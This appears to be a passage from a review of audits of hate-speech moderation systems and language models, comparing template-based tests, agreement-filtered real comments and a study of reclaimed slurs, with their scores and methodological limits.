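Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built all their test sentences from parts. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and adds a hostile phrase and sometimes a call for action. Every group gets the same 7,668 hateful sentences, with only the group's name changed. To look for false positives, they also wrote 3,030 positive and neutral sentences per group. The groups range from Christians and Asians to occupations, political camps and "stupid people", and some of the names are slurs.

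Fasching and Lelkes tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and the general language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. Average hate scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. These averages are hard to compare because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in each system, so comparing groups within one system is more informative. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average of 0.81 and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.42, while Mistral's gave them 0.97 and 0.94. According to Fasching and Lelkes, OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40, so many hateful sentences about "woke people" must have gone unflagged.

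Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1, and both seemed to react to the group itself. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Perspective gave positive sentences about "stupid people" an average of 0.60, although the group name that the researchers chose contains the insult.

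These results depend on the word chosen for each group, not on what annotators thought a sentence was about. The study lists neutral names and slurs for some of the same groups as separate entries, and their scores differ widely. A result for "Black people" as a whole would therefore depend on how an auditor combined the entries.

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, also uses constructed sentences with known targets, but its tests are smaller and more varied. Each sentence tests one ability, such as recognising that a reply quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. Hartmann and colleagues summarise the results as showing that Perspective made fewer kinds of mistake than freely available models but still struggled with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. HateCheck found that Perspective sometimes over-moderated particular groups, but not systematically. That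 seems to conflict with the template results of Proebsting and colleagues, in which Perspective's median score for acceptable LGBT sentences was 3.6 times the overall median. The two tests used different sentences and measures, and probably different versions of the service, so constructed tests can disagree even when the targets are known.

### Constructed text or real comments

With constructed text, auditors don't need to choose a membership cutoff or estimate purity. Every group also gets the same sentences with only the name changed, so any difference in scores must come from the name. With real comments, a group's false positive rate can be high because people discuss that group in harsher contexts, even if identity doesn't affect the service's scores.

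Even when the target is known, the correct label may not be obvious. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" and counted them as implicit hate speech. Sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur received an average score of 0.62 across the seven systems. Claude scored sentences with anti-Black slurs from 0.86 to almost 1, and OpenAI's moderation service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. Whether Claude over-moderated or OpenAI under-moderated depends on whether praise that uses a slur is hateful. Readers may also disagree about the target, as the annotators of the *SEAHateCheck* test cases did.

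A large number of constructed sentences can also be misleading. The 7,668 hateful sentences for each group combine about 54 hostile phrases with different openings and endings, so results on them reflect those phrases more than hate speech in general. None of the sentences refers to a group indirectly, through a practice, a place or a code word, and Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that templates can't reproduce coded language. In the sample that Hartmann and colleagues read, unfamiliar ways of naming the target accounted for 8% to 15% of the hateful texts that moderation services missed, and a template test would find almost none of those errors.

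Developers can also train their models on template sentences. On the templates tested, the ratios for OpenAI's flags were at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. This suggests that the training worked for most of the group names it covered, though it is not evidence that the service treats real comments about those groups fairly.

An auditor can learn more from testing a service on both real comments and constructed sentences than from enlarging either set. A gap that appears only in real comments, such as the one for non-Christian religions, could come from the target labels, the topics people discuss or the service's reaction to those topics. A gap that appears in both is harder to attribute to labelling. The evidence that services over-moderate comments about LGBTQIA+ people comes from both kinds of test, including templates,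 swapped sentences and hand-labelled comments.

### Keeping only the comments raters agree on

For *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), Sachdeva and Boudol used real comments from Measuring Hate Speech instead of constructing sentences. They kept only comments whose target seemed clear, requiring at least four raters and 75% agreement on a single target. This left 5,990 comments, or 12% of the corpus. They then asked nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, the same questions the human raters had answered.

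They placed the models' answers on the hatefulness scale set by human ratings, using the same kind of Rasch model as the original corpus. They adjusted each model's strictness separately for each target group.

All nine models scored below the median human on strictness, meaning they chose hateful answers more readily. The models also differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B had a strictness of −1.27 and GPT-5.4 had −0.18, so Llama's odds of choosing the next more hateful answer were about three times GPT-5.4's.

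The adjustments show whether a model is stricter than usual, meaning readier to call comments hateful, or more lenient when comments target a particular group. Of the 126 adjustments (one for each combination of nine models and 14 groups), 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models were stricter than usual on comments targeting Muslims, and most were stricter on those targeting Jewish people, but they were generally more lenient on those targeting gay people. On comments targeting Black people, models that scored higher on a general capability index were mostly more lenient than usual, while the lower-scoring models were all stricter. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 departed from their usual strictness for the most groups.

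"Expected" here means expected from the human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the raters are biased. If the raters underestimated hostility to Muslims, a model that judged it correctly would look oversensitive. Some models and groups also have thousands of ratings, so even a small departure can be statistically significant.

The 75% rule is well justified in this study because the survey asks whether a comment is respectful or insulting towards "the group(s) you previously identified", so a model that picked a different group from the human raters would be answering a different question. Restricting the sample to comments with an obvious target makes this less likely. Sachdeva and Boudol also collected the models' own answers about targets, but they report agreement only for the other ten questions. Comparing the target answers would show how often the models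 and the human raters chose the same group.

The rule also tends to exclude comments that refer to a group indirectly or concern several groups, and models may differ from people most on those comments. A model might recognise a slur that most raters missed, or classify a complaint about housing as an attack on immigrants. Neither kind of comment could affect the published adjustments much.

It is unclear how much of the loss comes from disagreement, because the study doesn't report how many comments each condition removed. Many comments in the public corpus have three ratings or fewer, so the four-rater minimum alone probably removed a large share. Sachdeva and Boudol could test the effect of the 75% rule by adding back comments with four raters and a 2–2 split, then estimating separate adjustments for them. If these matched the published adjustments, the disputed comments would make little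 difference. Survey details can affect the models' answers. Reversing the order of the questions made four models, including Llama 3.3 70B, significantly less likely to choose hateful answers.

### Reclaimed slurs

The identity of the writer can matter as much as the target. Some members of a group use a slur for their own group among themselves to show closeness or pride, which linguists call reclaiming the slur. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studied three such words, which it calls the f-word (an anti-gay slur), the n-word and the b-word. The researchers collected about 12,000 posts and, for each word, chose 100 that an automatic classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. Six to nine annotators per word, all from the community that the word targets (LGBTQIA+ people, Black people or women), then labelled the posts.

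The audit assigned each post to a community based only on the word it contained, which led to errors typical of word lists. Some posts used the f-word to mean cigarettes, its ordinary meaning in British English, and some used the b-word to mean a dog. One of the largest gaps between Perspective and the annotators was for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once. Perspective's identity attack score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post.

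Annotators from the same community also disagreed about whom the slur was directed at. They could choose the writer, another individual, people inside or outside the community, a known subset of people or a broader group. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16 for the f-word, 0.19 for the n-word and 0.24 for the b-word, far below the 0.72 for sexual orientation as a target in Measuring Hate Speech. The questions differ, because the annotators of slurs already knew which community the word referred to and had no information about the writer or the conversation. Recruiting members of a community therefore doesn't remove the need for context.

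The researchers then asked each annotator whether a moderation system should report the post, first assuming the writer belonged to the community and then assuming they didn't. The table gives the average gap between the share of annotators who said yes and Perspective's identity attack score.

| Word | Writer assumed to belong to the community | Writer assumed not to belong |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
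| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores are close to the annotators' view of posts by outsiders and far from their view of posts by Black writers. Perspective never scored a post with that word below 0.40. A gap of 0.14 is about as small as a test with six annotators could produce. If half the community would report a post and Perspective scored it at exactly 0.5, the share who would report it among six randomly chosen members would still differ from that score by 0.16 on average. The gaps for the b-word are therefore hard to tell apart from chance, while the gap of 0.42 is clearly larger than chance would usually produce.

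The study is small, and its annotators came from professional networks of AI researchers, so it can't show how Black or gay social media users in general would judge these posts. Its strongest result doesn't depend on that generalisation, because the same annotators judged the same text differently depending on who had written it. Subgroups based on which groups a comment mentions don't record who wrote it. An auditor could correctly place every post with the n-word in the Black subgroup and still be unable to tell which flags were false positives.

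Hartmann and colleagues found no reclaimed slurs among the Perspective errors they read, although slurs and profanity accounted for many of those errors. This may be because their posts came from ToxiGen and HateXplain, which don't identify the writer, so a coder would often have been unable to recognise a reclaimed use.

After Perspective closes at the end of December 2026, nobody will be able to repeat these tests on it, and an auditor who wants to try a different membership cutoff will need saved scores. The benchmark from Proebsting and colleagues includes group tags and the outputs of all five services for each of its roughly 568,000 texts, so its comments from Civil Comments could be regrouped at several cutoffs without querying Perspective again.
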